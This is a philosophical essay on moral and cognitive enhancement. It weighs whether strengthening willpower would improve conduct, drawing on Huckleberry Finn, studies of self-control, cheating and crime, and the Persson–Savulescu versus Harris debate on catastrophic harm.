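Schaefer makes two replies to the Huck case. The first is that Twain made it up, and that it is striking because it is so unusual. When people think of someone who fails to do what he believes he should, they usually imagine someone like the reluctant donor. The second reply explains why we should expect cases like Huck's to be unusual. A moral judgment takes in a wider range of considerations than an impulse does, and a considered judgment has held up against at least some competing arguments. So when judgment and impulse conflict, we should expect the judgment to be right more often. Schaefer says that an intervention must, at a minimum, make people act better more often than it makes them act worse, but it doesn't have to improve everyone's conduct every time.

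He is surely right about most of daily life. People break promises, lose their tempers and put off visiting sick relatives, and they are seldom right to do so. His argument about the range of considerations is less convincing when a whole society shares a mistake. Huck takes several considerations into account, but nearly all come from the same slaveholding community, so they aren't independent checks on one another. Huck's sympathy responds to little besides Jim, and Jim's interests are what the community's principles leave out.

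Schaefer's paper contains another considered judgment that went badly wrong. He takes from John Stuart Mill the example of Marcus Aurelius, the philosopher-emperor who decided that Rome needed religious unity and so had to suppress Christianity. Schaefer uses the example to show that even wise people are fallible and that others must be free to disagree with them. He can consistently hold that considered judgments are fallible but still more reliable than impulses. But open disagreement may take generations to correct a mistake, and in the meantime a Christian might be safer with a jailer who is too weak-willed to carry out his orders.

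Schaefer would also let people remove their own unwanted desires, provided nobody pressures them into it. He finds it reassuring that only people with strong moral convictions would go to the trouble, but those convictions can be bad. An SS man ashamed of his nausea, for example, would have had good reason to volunteer.

### Discipline for the sake of future people

Weakness of will may also do harm on a very large scale. Crutchfield, in *Protecting Future Generations by Enhancing Current Generations*, argues that people alive today have a collective duty to protect future generations, above all from climate change. One person's driving or meat-eating makes no noticeable difference to the climate, but each public lapse can encourage others, because anyone who sees a neighbor lapse may decide that the common effort is failing and that their own sacrifices are wasted.

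Crutchfield thinks even intelligent, motivated and empathetic people will slip up, and he notes that diet advice often includes "cheat days" because nobody expects perfect discipline. He also accepts that people can't have a duty they are unable to fulfill. So either we give up our duty to future generations or we become more disciplined. He doubts that schools could teach enough self-discipline in time. He favors a biomedical treatment, though he admits there is no obvious candidate.

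He probably overstates how fragile cooperation is, since tax systems survive a lot of cheating. But if he is even partly right, anyone who defends weakness of will because it protected Jim must also consider how it may harm people not yet born.

His argument assumes that people already understand what they ought to do and want to do it, which he concedes is false of most people. When the shared project is bad, the same discipline makes it harder to stop. The policemen at Józefów felt that anyone who refused to shoot was leaving the "dirty work" to his comrades, and a cooperative person might see a neighbor who won't do his share for the climate in the same way. Lapses can spread in bad projects too. Browning describes Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. In a standard version, two-thirds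 obeyed to the end. When Milgram placed volunteers in a group whose other members, all actors, refused to go on, 90% of the volunteers also stopped. A population that never lapsed might cut its emissions as planned, but it might also carry out a persecution that no one refused to join.

### Counting lapses and weighing them

Schaefer's minimum standard counts how often an intervention improves conduct. Frequency is a natural measure of moral improvement, and an encyclopedia entry that Douglas wrote with Lisa Forsberg gives doing the right thing more often as one example of such improvement. Schaefer leaves open whether to require more than a bare majority, such as seven times out of nine. But even a large margin does not reflect how much is at stake each time.

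Suppose a treatment prevents many lapses, and a fraction q of them would have stopped a wrong, as Huck's did. Let b be the average benefit of preventing an ordinary lapse, and h the average harm of preventing one like Huck's. The treatment does more good than harm only if (1 − q) × b is greater than q × h. If q is 1%, the treatment improves conduct 99 times out of 100 and easily passes Schaefer's test, but it still does more harm than good if h is more than 99 times b. Sending a man back to slavery is certainly more than 99 times as bad as skipping a dental appointment, but it isn't 99 times as bad as failing to make a donation that would have saved several lives. Whether the treatment does more good than harm therefore depends on which ordinary lapses it would prevent, and Schaefer's donor and Crutchfield's future generations are good reasons not to assume that b is small.

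It also depends on when and where people take the treatment, because q varies between societies. Mistaken moral judgments often come from ideologies that millions of people share. The novelist and critic McCarthy (1964) quotes Arendt's remark that evil in the Third Reich no longer had "the quality of temptation", by which most people recognize it. McCarthy adds that Eichmann believed, or at least told himself, that acting against one's inclinations was virtuous in itself. Under such a regime, an official may feel tempted to let someone go and be proud of resisting.

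Even in such a society, most lapses are probably ordinary. A slaveholder drinks more than he meant to and puts off writing to his mother, and his judgment on these matters is sound. q may be tiny across all his lapses, but it could be well over half among the few that affect his slaves. A survey of everyday weakness of will could therefore support Schaefer's claim about frequency and still miss the cases that matter most. Treatments for a particular problem, such as addiction, are easier to defend than a general increase in willpower, because the judgment they help someone act on ("I should stop drinking") rarely endangers anyone else.

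### What Twain's novel supports

The most detailed objection to Bennett's reading of Huck comes from Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*. He argues that Bennett neglects the last part of the book, as does the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who thinks that Huck has unconsciously come to see Jim as a person. In that part, Jim is a prisoner on a plantation, and Huck's friend Tom Sawyer insists on turning the rescue into an adventure story. For three weeks the boys fill Jim's cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in his food, and it damages his teeth when he bites it. Huck is pleased with how well the trick worked. When it comes out that Tom has known all along that Miss Watson freed Jim in her will, Huck doesn't blame him for hiding it.

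Clarke finds limits to Huck's sympathy in chapter 16 as well. Huck feels sorry for the owner of Jim's children, a man he has never met, but expresses no pity for the children or their mother. Clarke also argues that Huck could have imagined a morality without slavery. Abolitionists often crossed the river from Illinois into Missouri, and Huck knows what an abolitionist is, because he expects people to call him one for keeping Jim's secret. He disapproves of selling slaves away from their families but never questions slavery itself. When Jim gives up his chance to escape so that a doctor can treat Tom's bullet wound, Huck decides that Jim must be "white inside". This lets him admire Jim and still believe that slavery is right for other black people.

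Clarke's evidence seriously weakens the idea that sympathy is a reliable check on bad principles, since Huck's principles often decide whom he sympathizes with. It does less damage to the argument about willpower, because Clarke accepts that sympathy helped Huck resist his conscience in chapter 16, and one such case is enough to show that a stronger will can make things worse. His reading suggests that this kind of weakness mostly protects people the wrongdoer knows and likes. Himmler complained of something similar in Poznań, when he mocked Germans who approved of extermination in general but each had "his one decent Jew". Such exceptions leave the policy in place, though they may save the individuals concerned.

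Philosophers also disagree about how to judge Huck himself, though Jim escapes the slave hunters whichever of them is right. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) notes that a victory of sympathy over morality, even a welcome one, is also a victory of irrationality over reason. According to *Veganism, Moral Motivation and False Consciousness*, Arpaly and others doubt that acting against one's better judgment is always irrational, since the judgment may be faulty. James Montmarquet holds that Huck deserves no praise, because he doesn't believe that he should help Jim. Taylor (2012), in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, replies that many of our moral responses to other people don't depend on such beliefs.

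Clarke concludes from the novel that people need to deliberate consciously about their moral assumptions, which Huck gives up doing at the end of chapter 16. This partly supports Schaefer, who could say that Huck's judgment about slavery was never properly considered. More deliberation might have led Huck to question slavery, although *Procedural Moral Enhancement* raises the worry that a better reasoner might have turned Jim in. But a treatment for akrasia helps a person act on whatever judgment they have reached, however little thought went into it. If Huck had taken one before he met the slave hunters, he would have given Jim up before thinking any further.

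## What studies of self-control and wrongdoing have found

Huck Finn protected Jim because he was too weak-willed to turn him in, but a novel can't show how often weakness of will leads people to do the right thing. Researchers have watched students cheat for small sums, followed children into adulthood, and taught violent young men to stop and think. Most of these studies find that people with more self-control behave better. Some also find that people use self-control to do wrong, as one would expect of a morally neutral capacity.

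### Cheating inside a brain scanner

Psychologists disagree about whether honesty takes effort. The "Will" hypothesis is that people are selfish by default and need self-control to be honest. The "Grace" hypothesis is that they are honest by default and need self-control to cheat. In *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) argue that the two hypotheses are true of different people. They studied 40 volunteers, 30 of them women, from an online community for university students.

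Each volunteer lay in an MRI scanner and looked at pairs of cartoon pictures for six seconds at a time. The researchers said that every pair differed in three places, and they offered 5, 20 or 40 cents each time a volunteer reported finding all three. Volunteers had to point out the differences only on a few marked trials. But half the ordinary pairs, 72 of 144, had only one or two differences, so anyone who claimed the money for one of these was cheating. The researchers could therefore tell which answers were false, whereas many earlier experiments asked people to report private coin flips, which can show that a person probably cheated but not on which flips. The researchers told the volunteers that the study was about visual search for marketing purposes, and nobody guessed its real purpose.

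A volunteer who cheated at every opportunity could earn about €35, and one who never cheated about €7.50. On average, volunteers cheated at 26% of their opportunities, but half cheated at 14% or fewer, and 5% passed up only one or two. They cheated more often when the lie was smaller, on 36% of the pairs with two differences and 16% of the pairs with one.

One study examined cognitive control, which here means holding back a ready response in favor of another. The most important brain region was the left inferior frontal gyrus, which helps people inhibit responses. More activity there was associated with honest answers in volunteers who cheated a lot, but with cheating in those who rarely cheated.

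The published model gives a rough estimate of the level of cheating at which the pattern reverses. Let s be how much a person cheated overall, in standard deviations above or below the average. If the researchers standardized their measures, as their plots suggest, one extra unit of control-related activity changes the log odds of cheating on a given trial by about 0.42 − 0.38s. The odds more than double for someone who hardly ever cheated (s = −1) and fall by nearly 30% for someone who took 78% of the opportunities (s = 2). The effect is zero at about s = 1.1, which corresponds to cheating on roughly 55% of opportunities. Most volunteers cheated much less than that, so for most of them control-related activity went with cheating.

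This result is good evidence for the view that self-control is neutral, but it shows control overriding people's usual tendencies rather than amplifying them. If control amplified cheaters' dishonesty, they should have cheated more when they exerted more control, but they cheated less. If the brain activity did cause the choices, strengthening everyone's control would make cheaters more honest and honest people less so, and the two groups would become more alike.

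That is a large supposition, because the researchers measured brain activity but did not change it. The region may also respond to any unusual answer. A habitual cheater says "yes" on almost every trial, so "no" breaks a habit of answering as well as a habit of cheating. The sample was small, and the researchers sorted people into cheaters and honest participants by their behavior in the same task. They admit that this behavior may not reflect a stable trait. A habit in a game also isn't the same as a value. A student who keeps claiming 20 cents he hasn't earned may think cheating is wrong but be too weak-willed to stop, or he may see nothing wrong with it, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

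Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus doesn't prove that people were exercising control, because the region has several functions. The team's next study, *Cognitive control promotes either honesty or dishonesty, depending on one's moral default* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2021), addressed this problem by recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) while people did the Stroop color-naming test, which has nothing to do with honesty. The researchers used these recordings to identify a signature of control. This signature helped predict people's choices in a separate cheating task, and again it was associated with honesty in cheaters and with cheating in honest people. According to a press release from the Society for Neuroscience, the signature was a strengthening of theta brainwaves. The result makes the first study more credible, though it comes from the same laboratory and is also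 correlational.

In *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, a commentary on the scanner study, Abe describes control as a flexible means of overriding a disposition toward either one. He also asks whether a cheater's effort to be honest looks the same in the brain as an honest person's effort to cheat. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021), in *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, went back to the original 40 volunteers and found that the two efforts look different. A computer program trained on the patterns of 30 people identified the kind of override in the other ten with 78% accuracy overall. One explanation is that cheaters are holding back the desire for money, while honest people are holding back the wish to think well of themselves. If so, a treatment might in principle strengthen the useful kind of override more than the harmful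 kind. But the study found only a difference in activity patterns among 40 people, so such a treatment is still a long way off.

### Stress, haste and a full memory

To find out whether control has any effect, researchers have to change it. In *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023) tried to weaken it through stress. First, 120 students did half of the picture task to measure how much they normally cheated. A random selection of them then held one hand in ice-cold water and, between immersions, counted backward from 2043 in steps of 17, while an unsympathetic experimenter corrected their mistakes and a camera appeared to film them. The others held a hand in lukewarm water and counted to 25. Everyone then did the second half of the task.

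The main analysis covered 96 people, leaving out the most extreme cheaters and the most honest participants because they had little room to change. Average cheating rose from 39% to 43% in the stressed group and barely changed in the other. More importantly, stressed students who had cheated often now cheated more, while very honest ones became slightly more honest. This is what one would expect if self-control helps people override their habits and stress weakens it. Because the change was larger among cheaters, the result also suggests that protecting people's self-control under pressure would restrain cheaters more than it would corrupt honest people.

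Random assignment makes this better evidence about cause than the brain studies, but only about the effects of stress. The researchers didn't measure anyone's cognitive control or check that the ice water had raised stress hormones. When they included all 120 students, the effect was mainly confined to the cheaters.

Another method is to give people a second mental task. Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, had people report private die rolls for money while remembering strings of letters. If lying takes mental effort, people with longer strings to remember should lie less, and in two of the three experiments they did. This suggests that spare mental capacity makes some lies easier, though a small lie about a die roll hardly reflects a settled aim. Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*,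 found that when the correct answer was unclear, people who had been honest in clear cases took longer to respond than dishonest people did and gave fewer answers that favored themselves. This result fits less well with the idea that honest people are honest without trying.

The largest recent experiment found no effect of haste on cheating. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, published their hypotheses and main analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward. They had 764 people in China roll a die on their phones, roll it twice more, and then report the first roll for a payment of one to six yuan. Half had 13 seconds to finish, and the rest had no time limit. About 27% of the hurried group and 25% of the unhurried group cheated, a difference well within chance. However, the time limit was mild, since the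 unhurried group took only about 14 seconds, compared with about 10 for the hurried group.

Cheng and colleagues also explored whether the effect of haste depended on character, which bears more directly on amplification. They measured moral identity, meaning how much being a moral person matters to someone's self-image. Haste more than tripled the odds of cheating among people with a strong moral identity but made no detectable difference among people with a weak one. If a strong moral identity is a sign of an honest default, this result contradicts the stress experiment, where pressure made honest people a little more honest.

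This interaction may well be a fluke, since it was the only one of the ten tested to reach significance (p = 0.046). If none of the ten were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one such result. The study also measured Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people. Machiavellian participants cheated more. Amplification would predict that extra time made them cheat more still, but there was no reliable sign of this. That is only weak evidence against amplification, because there is little to plan in a few seconds with a die.

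In *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, people made more aggressive choices after exercising self-control for a long time. That would support the everyday view that self-control restrains aggression. But Cheng and colleagues point out that psychologists now strongly dispute whether exerting self-control uses it up, since careful replications have often found effects close to zero.

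### Low self-control and ordinary crime

The criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued in *A General Theory of Crime* (1990) that low self-control is a main reason why people commit crimes, and hundreds of studies have since tested the idea. *It's Time* (Vazsonyi, Mikuška and Kelley, 2017) combined 99 of them from 2000 to 2010. The average correlation between low self-control and deviance, which ranged from substance use to violence, was 0.415 in studies that measured both at once and 0.345 in studies that measured deviance later. A correlation of 0.415 is strong for human behavior, but it accounts for only about 17% of the variation between people.

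Other reviews report smaller figures. De Ridder, Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2012), in *Taking Stock of Self-Control*, pooled 102 studies with 32,648 participants and found small to medium links between self-control and many kinds of behavior. Vazsonyi and colleagues put that review's correlations for deviance between 0.15 and 0.25. Tehrani and Yamini (2020), in *Parenting practices, self-control and anti-social behaviors*, analyzed 72 articles covering 94,604 people and estimated a standardized effect of 0.27. These figures are smaller partly because Vazsonyi and colleagues adjusted theirs upward to allow for unreliable questionnaires. All the reviews agree on the direction of the link.

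The best-known evidence that low self-control precedes crime comes from a study of 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers, trained observers and the children themselves rated the children's self-control between the ages of 3 and 11. *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues, 2011) reports that by the age of 32, 43% of the fifth with the least self-control had a criminal conviction, compared with 13% of the fifth with the most. The link persisted after the researchers accounted for intelligence and social class, and it appeared across the whole range of self-control. In a separate British sample of twins raised together, the twin with less self-control at five tended to behave worse at twelve than the other.

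These findings support Schaefer's claim that weakness of will usually does more harm than good. They fit the view that most crimes are impulsive and that self-control lets people override the impulse. However, none of the studies observed people overriding impulses, and self-controlled children may also have cared more about other people or had more to lose from a conviction. The studies therefore don't establish that override explains the findings. They also give little sign that self-control typically amplifies the values people already hold.

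The evidence is also somewhat circular. Vazsonyi and colleagues mention the criminologist Ronald Akers's old complaint that the theory is true by definition, because its supporters treat reckless behavior as both a sign and a result of low self-control. The Dunedin ratings partly avoid this problem because they came years before the convictions, but they included impulsive aggression and so counted some early misbehavior as poor self-control.

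The strength of the link also varies with the type of wrongdoing. In the 2017 review, it was strongest for physical violence and for general measures of deviance. It was among the weakest for academic and organizational dishonesty, such as cheating on an exam or at work, though low self-control still went with such dishonesty on average. That makes sense, since a punch needs no preparation and embezzlement often does. A pension fraud that takes ten careful steps is even less like impulsive violence.

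### Teaching young men to slow down

If low self-control causes crime, teaching self-control should reduce crime. The most impressive trials, in Chicago and Liberia, used cognitive behavioral therapy, which trains people to notice and question the thoughts that lead to their actions.

In Chicago, the nonprofit Youth Guidance runs a program called Becoming a Man for boys in poor neighborhoods. In one exercise, a boy has thirty seconds to get a ball out of his partner's fist. Most try force. The counselor then asks why nobody asked for the ball, and the partners often admit they would have handed it over. The boys learn to check whether their first reading of a situation is right before they act.

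*Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reports two randomized trials of the program, with 2,740 and 2,064 boys. Taking part reduced arrests during the program by 28% to 35%, and arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50%. In the first trial, which followed the boys for longer, the program also increased the share who finished school, but its effect on arrests did not clearly last after it ended. In a third trial, a similar course at a juvenile detention center reduced returns to the center by 21%.

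Heller and colleagues looked for signs that the boys had gained self-control or perseverance and found none, though they call their data on this "not ideal". They favor the explanation that the boys learned to slow down. In a game that gave them a reason to retaliate against another player, boys from the program took much longer to decide. If that explanation is right, the trials show override, because a boy who would have thrown a punch stops to ask whether the situation calls for one. There was no sign that the program made the boys on average more effective at crime.

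The trials didn't separate the effect of teaching boys to slow down from the effect of the rest of the program, so they weren't a test of capacity enhancement alone. Heller and colleagues stress that the course didn't forbid fighting, since a boy who never fights back may not be safe in some neighborhoods. But the program also has a list of core values, including integrity, accountability and respect for women, and the boys spent many hours with an adult they could admire.

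The Liberian program went further in trying to change people's aims. For *Reducing Crime and Violence* (2017), Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan recruited 999 men in Monrovia, many of whom lived by theft or drug dealing. They randomly assigned the men to eight weeks of therapy, $200 in cash, the therapy followed by the cash, or neither. The therapy taught planning, patience and control of anger, and encouraged the men to think of themselves as ordinary members of society. Men in therapy cut their hair, dressed differently, and practiced going into banks and shops where they had never felt welcome.

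Therapy alone and cash alone reduced crime at first, but the effects faded within a year. Among men who received both, crime and violence were still much lower a year later. Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) traced the men ten years after the program and reported in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* that drug selling and participation in theft and robbery were down by about half among those who had received both. Therapy alone had a smaller and less certain effect. The men who had been at the highest risk to begin with improved most.

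That last result should reassure anyone who expects self-control training to make bad people worse. The evidence is mostly self-reported, although the researchers checked a sample of the early answers by having local staff spend several days getting to know the men. A more serious problem for the question about capacities is that the therapy taught the men patience and also taught them to see themselves as something other than criminals. The design separates the effects of therapy from those of cash, but it can't separate the effects of better planning from those of a new identity. Some of the men probably revised their aims, as the therapists intended. A trial of capacity-only enhancement would need another group that learned to plan and control anger without the lessons about identity.

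### The psychopathic offenders of Oak Ridge

The best-known evidence that a treatment can make dangerous people more dangerous comes from Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. From the late 1960s to the late 1970s, it ran a therapeutic community in which patients lived together and provided most of the treatment themselves. In *An Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths and Other Mentally Disordered Offenders*, Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992) compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in the program with similar offenders who had mostly gone to prison, following them for an average of about ten years.

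The researchers grouped the men by whether they had psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation, lack of remorse and a history of antisocial behavior. Among men without the disorder, 22% of those who had been through the program committed another violent offense, compared with 39% of those who hadn't. The result was reversed among psychopathic men, with 77% of the treated men and 55% of the untreated men committing another violent offense.

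Harris and Rice later suggested that the program may have taught its patients to read other people's feelings, talk persuasively about emotions and delay gratification. Most men used these skills to get along with people, but psychopathic men may have used them to manipulate and exploit people, which would be amplification in its strong form.

The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. Nobody measured whether the psychopathic men had become better at reading people or at waiting for what they wanted. Entry to the program wasn't random, so the treated men may have differed from the others in ways the matching didn't account for. The researchers also had to score psychopathy afterward from old files.

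During the treatment, patients took LSD and other drugs, spent days together naked in a sealed room, and had power over one another's privileges and punishments. They had little contact with professional staff, and refusing to take part was very difficult. A callous man might come out of this more violent because it had confirmed his view that people are there to be controlled. His values would then have changed for the worse, which is a different danger from amplification and needs a different remedy.

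Later results with other treatments have been more encouraging. *Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features* (Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues, 2006) compared 56 boys with marked psychopathic features, who had intensive treatment at a center in Wisconsin, with 85 similar boys who had the usual treatment in a juvenile prison. Over two years, the boys who had the usual treatment were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offense. The boys weren't randomly assigned in this study either, though the researchers adjusted for the differences they knew about. If a suitable treatment can reduce violence in such boys, the Oak Ridge result doesn't apply to all treatment of psychopathic people. The Oak Ridge result is still a good reason to report results for callous participants separately, because the program would have looked much better if Rice and colleagues had reported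 only the men without psychopathy.

### Callousness with good control

Many psychopathic offenders are impulsive, but some are callous and well controlled, and they are the natural group in which to look for amplification. In *Verbal Ability and Delinquency*, Muñoz, Frick and colleagues (2008) did so with verbal ability, which isn't self-control but is another capacity that serves many aims. They note that poor verbal ability is normally a risk factor for serious delinquency, yet people with psychopathic traits often commit serious offenses without this impairment. Among the 100 detained adolescent boys they assessed, those who reported the most violence combined callous and unemotional traits with higher verbal ability. These boys also had the weakest sweat responses when the researchers provoked them, so they don't seem to have been hot-headed.

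Verbal ability went with more harm in boys who cared little about others, as amplification predicts. But all the boys were in detention, which could produce this pattern by itself. If articulate boys usually talk their way out of trouble, the ones who get locked up will be those whose violence was too serious or too frequent to explain away. Callous boys in ordinary schools might show a quite different pattern. The study also didn't change anyone's verbal ability, so it can't show what would happen if a callous boy became more articulate.

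Lasko and Chester (2021), in *What Makes a "Successful" Psychopath?*, examined impulse control in records of more than 1,300 serious adolescent offenders in the United States. Those who began with more of certain psychopathic traits, such as grandiosity and manipulativeness, developed greater control over their impulses and aggression. The increase was larger among those who reoffended less. This is mostly good news, because it suggests that control can restrain even people with unpleasant characters. It looks like override, or perhaps prudence, since a manipulative young man may have realized that assaults hurt his prospects. A study of reoffending would largely miss any legal ways in which he might now be exploiting people.

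Revenge provides the clearest examples of self-control serving aggression. Chester (2024), in *Aggression as successful self-control*, reviews findings that don't fit the usual account that violence begins when self-control fails. According to VCU News' summary, *Controlled cruelty* (2023), people often restrain themselves so that they can inflict greater retribution later. Someone who wants to shout at a rival but stays silent, then spends a month ruining the rival's career, has overridden an impulse and done more harm as a result. Here override is a step in amplification, because the person's settled aim is to hurt the rival and losing his temper would have spoiled it. A laboratory study that observed only the first five minutes would record successful self-control and miss the later harm.

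Neuroscience News, a science news site, reports that programs to strengthen self-control failed to curb violent tendencies in the studies Chester reviewed. This seems to conflict with the results from Chicago and Liberia. The difference may be that the Chicago and Liberia programs taught much more than restraint, since the boys learned to reconsider what was happening and the men had a different life to try out. If so, restraint alone might do less good than those trials suggest, though a brief news report is weak evidence for this. Chester's article is also a review of selected findings and doesn't estimate what share of aggression is controlled. It shows that the weak form of the amplification claim is true of aggression, but not that the strong form is.

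### What averages leave out about determined wrongdoers

An effect that is strong on average can still run the other way for a minority. In Dunedin, 13% of the most self-controlled fifth, about 25 people, had convictions by age 32. Some were no doubt convicted of minor or youthful offenses, and the figure doesn't show whether good planning helped any of them. It also omits anyone who planned well enough to avoid getting caught, so court records are bound to make self-control look somewhat more protective than it is, especially for crimes where care helps most.

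The reviews have a similar gap. Vazsonyi and colleagues left out research on personality disorders because doctors often diagnose such disorders from criminal behavior, which would make the correlation partly automatic. That made sense for testing a theory of crime, but it removed many of the studies most likely to include callous people with good self-control, so we can't confidently apply the average of 0.415 to such people.

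Randomized trials avoid some of these problems, but they have trouble detecting changes in rare crimes. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, 1,000 impulsive people each commit one assault a year, and ten others are each working on a serious crime that takes ten careful steps. A treatment that improves self-control cuts assaults by 40%, from 1,000 to 600. It also raises each planner's chance of success from 11% to 60%, as in the earlier fraudster example, so the expected number of successful plots rises from about one to about six.

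The treatment is a great success by any ordinary measure, but it does more harm than good if a successful plot is worse than about 80 assaults. A bombing in a crowded station would be that bad, though a modest fraud probably wouldn't. A trial with 2,000 people chosen at random from this city would have an 82% chance of including none of the ten planners. Even if it included one, nobody could learn much from whether a single plot succeeded. The trial would therefore detect the large fall in violence but not any effect on the plots.

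Researchers can improve the odds by recruiting dangerous people, as the Liberian team did. Encouragingly, the highest-risk men in that study improved the most. But the team found its recruits because their way of life was visible on the street, so it would have missed a patient embezzler with a steady job and no criminal record.

A disciplined swindler may also be hard to spot because people can take self-control as a sign of good character. INSEAD Knowledge's *Not All Heroes Wear Capes. They May Just Have More Willpower* describes experiments in which people rated strangers as morally better if they showed self-control in private matters, such as turning off the television to write a paper. In a game where participants could hand money to a partner and hope to get some back, they gave more to a partner who reported strong personal self-control, although both partners had the same scores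 for self-control toward others. That trust may usually be reasonable, given how often low self-control goes with crime. But visible discipline would help a swindler both carry out his plan and persuade his victims to give him their money.

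## The argument that cognitive enhancement alone makes catastrophe more likely

In the imaginary city of 100,000 people, the harm done by ten patient planners could outweigh the benefit of a treatment that prevented hundreds of assaults. Persson and Savulescu have a similar worry about humanity as a whole. They think cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which would put ever more destructive weapons within reach of the few people who want to use them. They first argued this in 2008, and according to Specker and colleagues, philosophers have debated moral enhancement intensely ever since.

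Cognitive enhancement can make catastrophe more likely even if only well-meaning people take the drug. It made the pension fraudster more dangerous by improving his own planning, but it could also help a conscientious biologist make a discovery that a stranger later turns into a weapon. Checking the motives of everyone who asked for the drug would therefore not remove the risk. The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, complains that Persson and Savulescu don't always distinguish cognitive enhancement from the scientific progress it would accelerate. The complaint is fair, since science will go on producing dangerous knowledge even if nobody takes an enhancer.

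### The five claims

The British philosopher John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the argument in full before attacking it. In paraphrase, it goes like this:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science progresses, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, small groups and even individuals become more able to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons.
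3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people are immoral enough to want to do this, a population as large as the Earth's is bound to include some of them, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Therefore scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, because it makes the misuse of ever more effective weapons likelier. Cognitive enhancement adds to this badness until people find and apply effective means of moral enhancement.

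Persson and Savulescu mention two other ways to get rid of the dangerous few: drastically shrinking the population or screening everyone's genes. They see no morally acceptable way of doing either well enough.

The conclusion is modest and would follow even if helping people were as easy as harming them. If science makes weapons more powerful and some people want to use them, then science is worse in that respect, however much good it also does. The claim that harming is easier, known as the harm-benefit asymmetry, matters to the question of whether the danger outweighs the gains. Harris has argued with Persson and Savulescu about this claim more than about anything else on the list.

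### A gunman, a driver and a hero on an airplane

Persson and Savulescu's original example of the asymmetry is the 2007 massacre at Virginia Tech, an American university, where Seung-Hui Cho shot 32 people dead in a couple of minutes. They think that people can almost never save 32 lives in so short a time.

Harris calls this "manifestly absurd". Someone who raises the alarm at a burning school may save more than 32 people in a few minutes. In December 2009, a passenger on Flight 253 tried to set off a bomb as the plane approached Detroit with 290 people on board. Jasper Schuringa, a Dutch film director, saw the smoke, jumped on the man and helped the crew subdue him. He probably saved about nine times as many people as Cho killed.

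Persson and Savulescu reply that they never denied such rescues happen. They mean that the chance to make one is rare and that nobody can arrange it for himself. A rescuer needs many people to be in danger and needs to be in a position to save them. By contrast, anyone with a car in a densely populated area could drive into a crowd on any day.

Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument here, since Schuringa had the chance to save 290 people only because somebody else was trying to kill them. However, huge numbers of people drive past crowds each morning and could steer into one, but hardly any of them want to. The car example is therefore good evidence that our safety depends on other people's motives, but much weaker evidence about how much harm to expect from them.

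Charity is a harder case for Persson and Savulescu. They accept that most people in rich countries could fairly easily save 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies, and that opportunity is open every day too. They answer that it exists only because the world is so unequal and because many good-natured people have built the agencies, so a donor can't take all the credit. They say that for a fair comparison we should imagine a world without laws and security measures against killing, in which "harm agencies" would kill people cheaply, just as charities now save people cheaply.

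This answer doesn't help much in predicting what enhancement would do. A donation saves the same people whoever gets the credit. Killers also depend on other people's work. Harris points out that firearms took centuries to develop, and if donors must share the credit with the charity, gunmen should share the blame with the gunsmith. An enhancement drug would also arrive in a world that already has police and charities but no organizations that arrange murders. In that world, a well-off person has many chances to save lives, though she can seldom save dozens by herself in one afternoon.

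### Smallpox and the speed of saving lives

Harris's best examples come from public health. A government can decide within minutes to buy medicines that may save thousands of people. A nurse could give polio vaccine on sugar lumps to 32 children in about the time that Cho took to kill 32 people. Smallpox killed between 300 and 500 million people in the twentieth century. When the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, the disease threatened 60% of the world's population and killed one victim in four. Harris argues that permanently preventing such a disease saves this year's victims and those of every year after.

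Persson and Savulescu reply that eradicating smallpox took ten years of work in every country, including the worst governed, whereas a deliberate epidemic could kill as many people much sooner and would require less medical knowledge. They estimate that the campaign took ten years to save 300 million lives, a figure they admit is generous. Their argument about speed is stronger than this estimate implies, because 300 million deaths over the twentieth century average 3 million a year. At that rate, eradication would need about a hundred years to save as many people as the disease had killed.

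Harris is right that a benefit isn't small just because it arrives slowly. A life saved in the eightieth year counts for as much as one saved in the first, and if smallpox never returns, the number of lives saved will eventually exceed the number of people the disease killed in the twentieth century. But the benefit lasts only as long as nobody brings the disease back, and some of the virus survives in government stores.

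Persson and Savulescu also argue that protecting everyone against smallpox would not necessarily make it harder to kill people. An attacker can choose another disease or another kind of weapon and needs only one that works, while people who want to protect the public have to think of all of them. This argument seems right, and it doesn't depend on how long vaccines take to develop or who deserves credit for them.

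### A life as a house of cards

Harris suspects that the asymmetry relies on a moral distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it, which he is sure Savulescu rejects. Persson and Savulescu answer that they need only a definition of benefiting someone, which is acting so that she is better off than she would have been without the action. A driver who stays on the road and doesn't hit a pedestrian hasn't benefited the pedestrian. If he had, benefiting people would be very easy, since we would do it whenever we didn't kill them.

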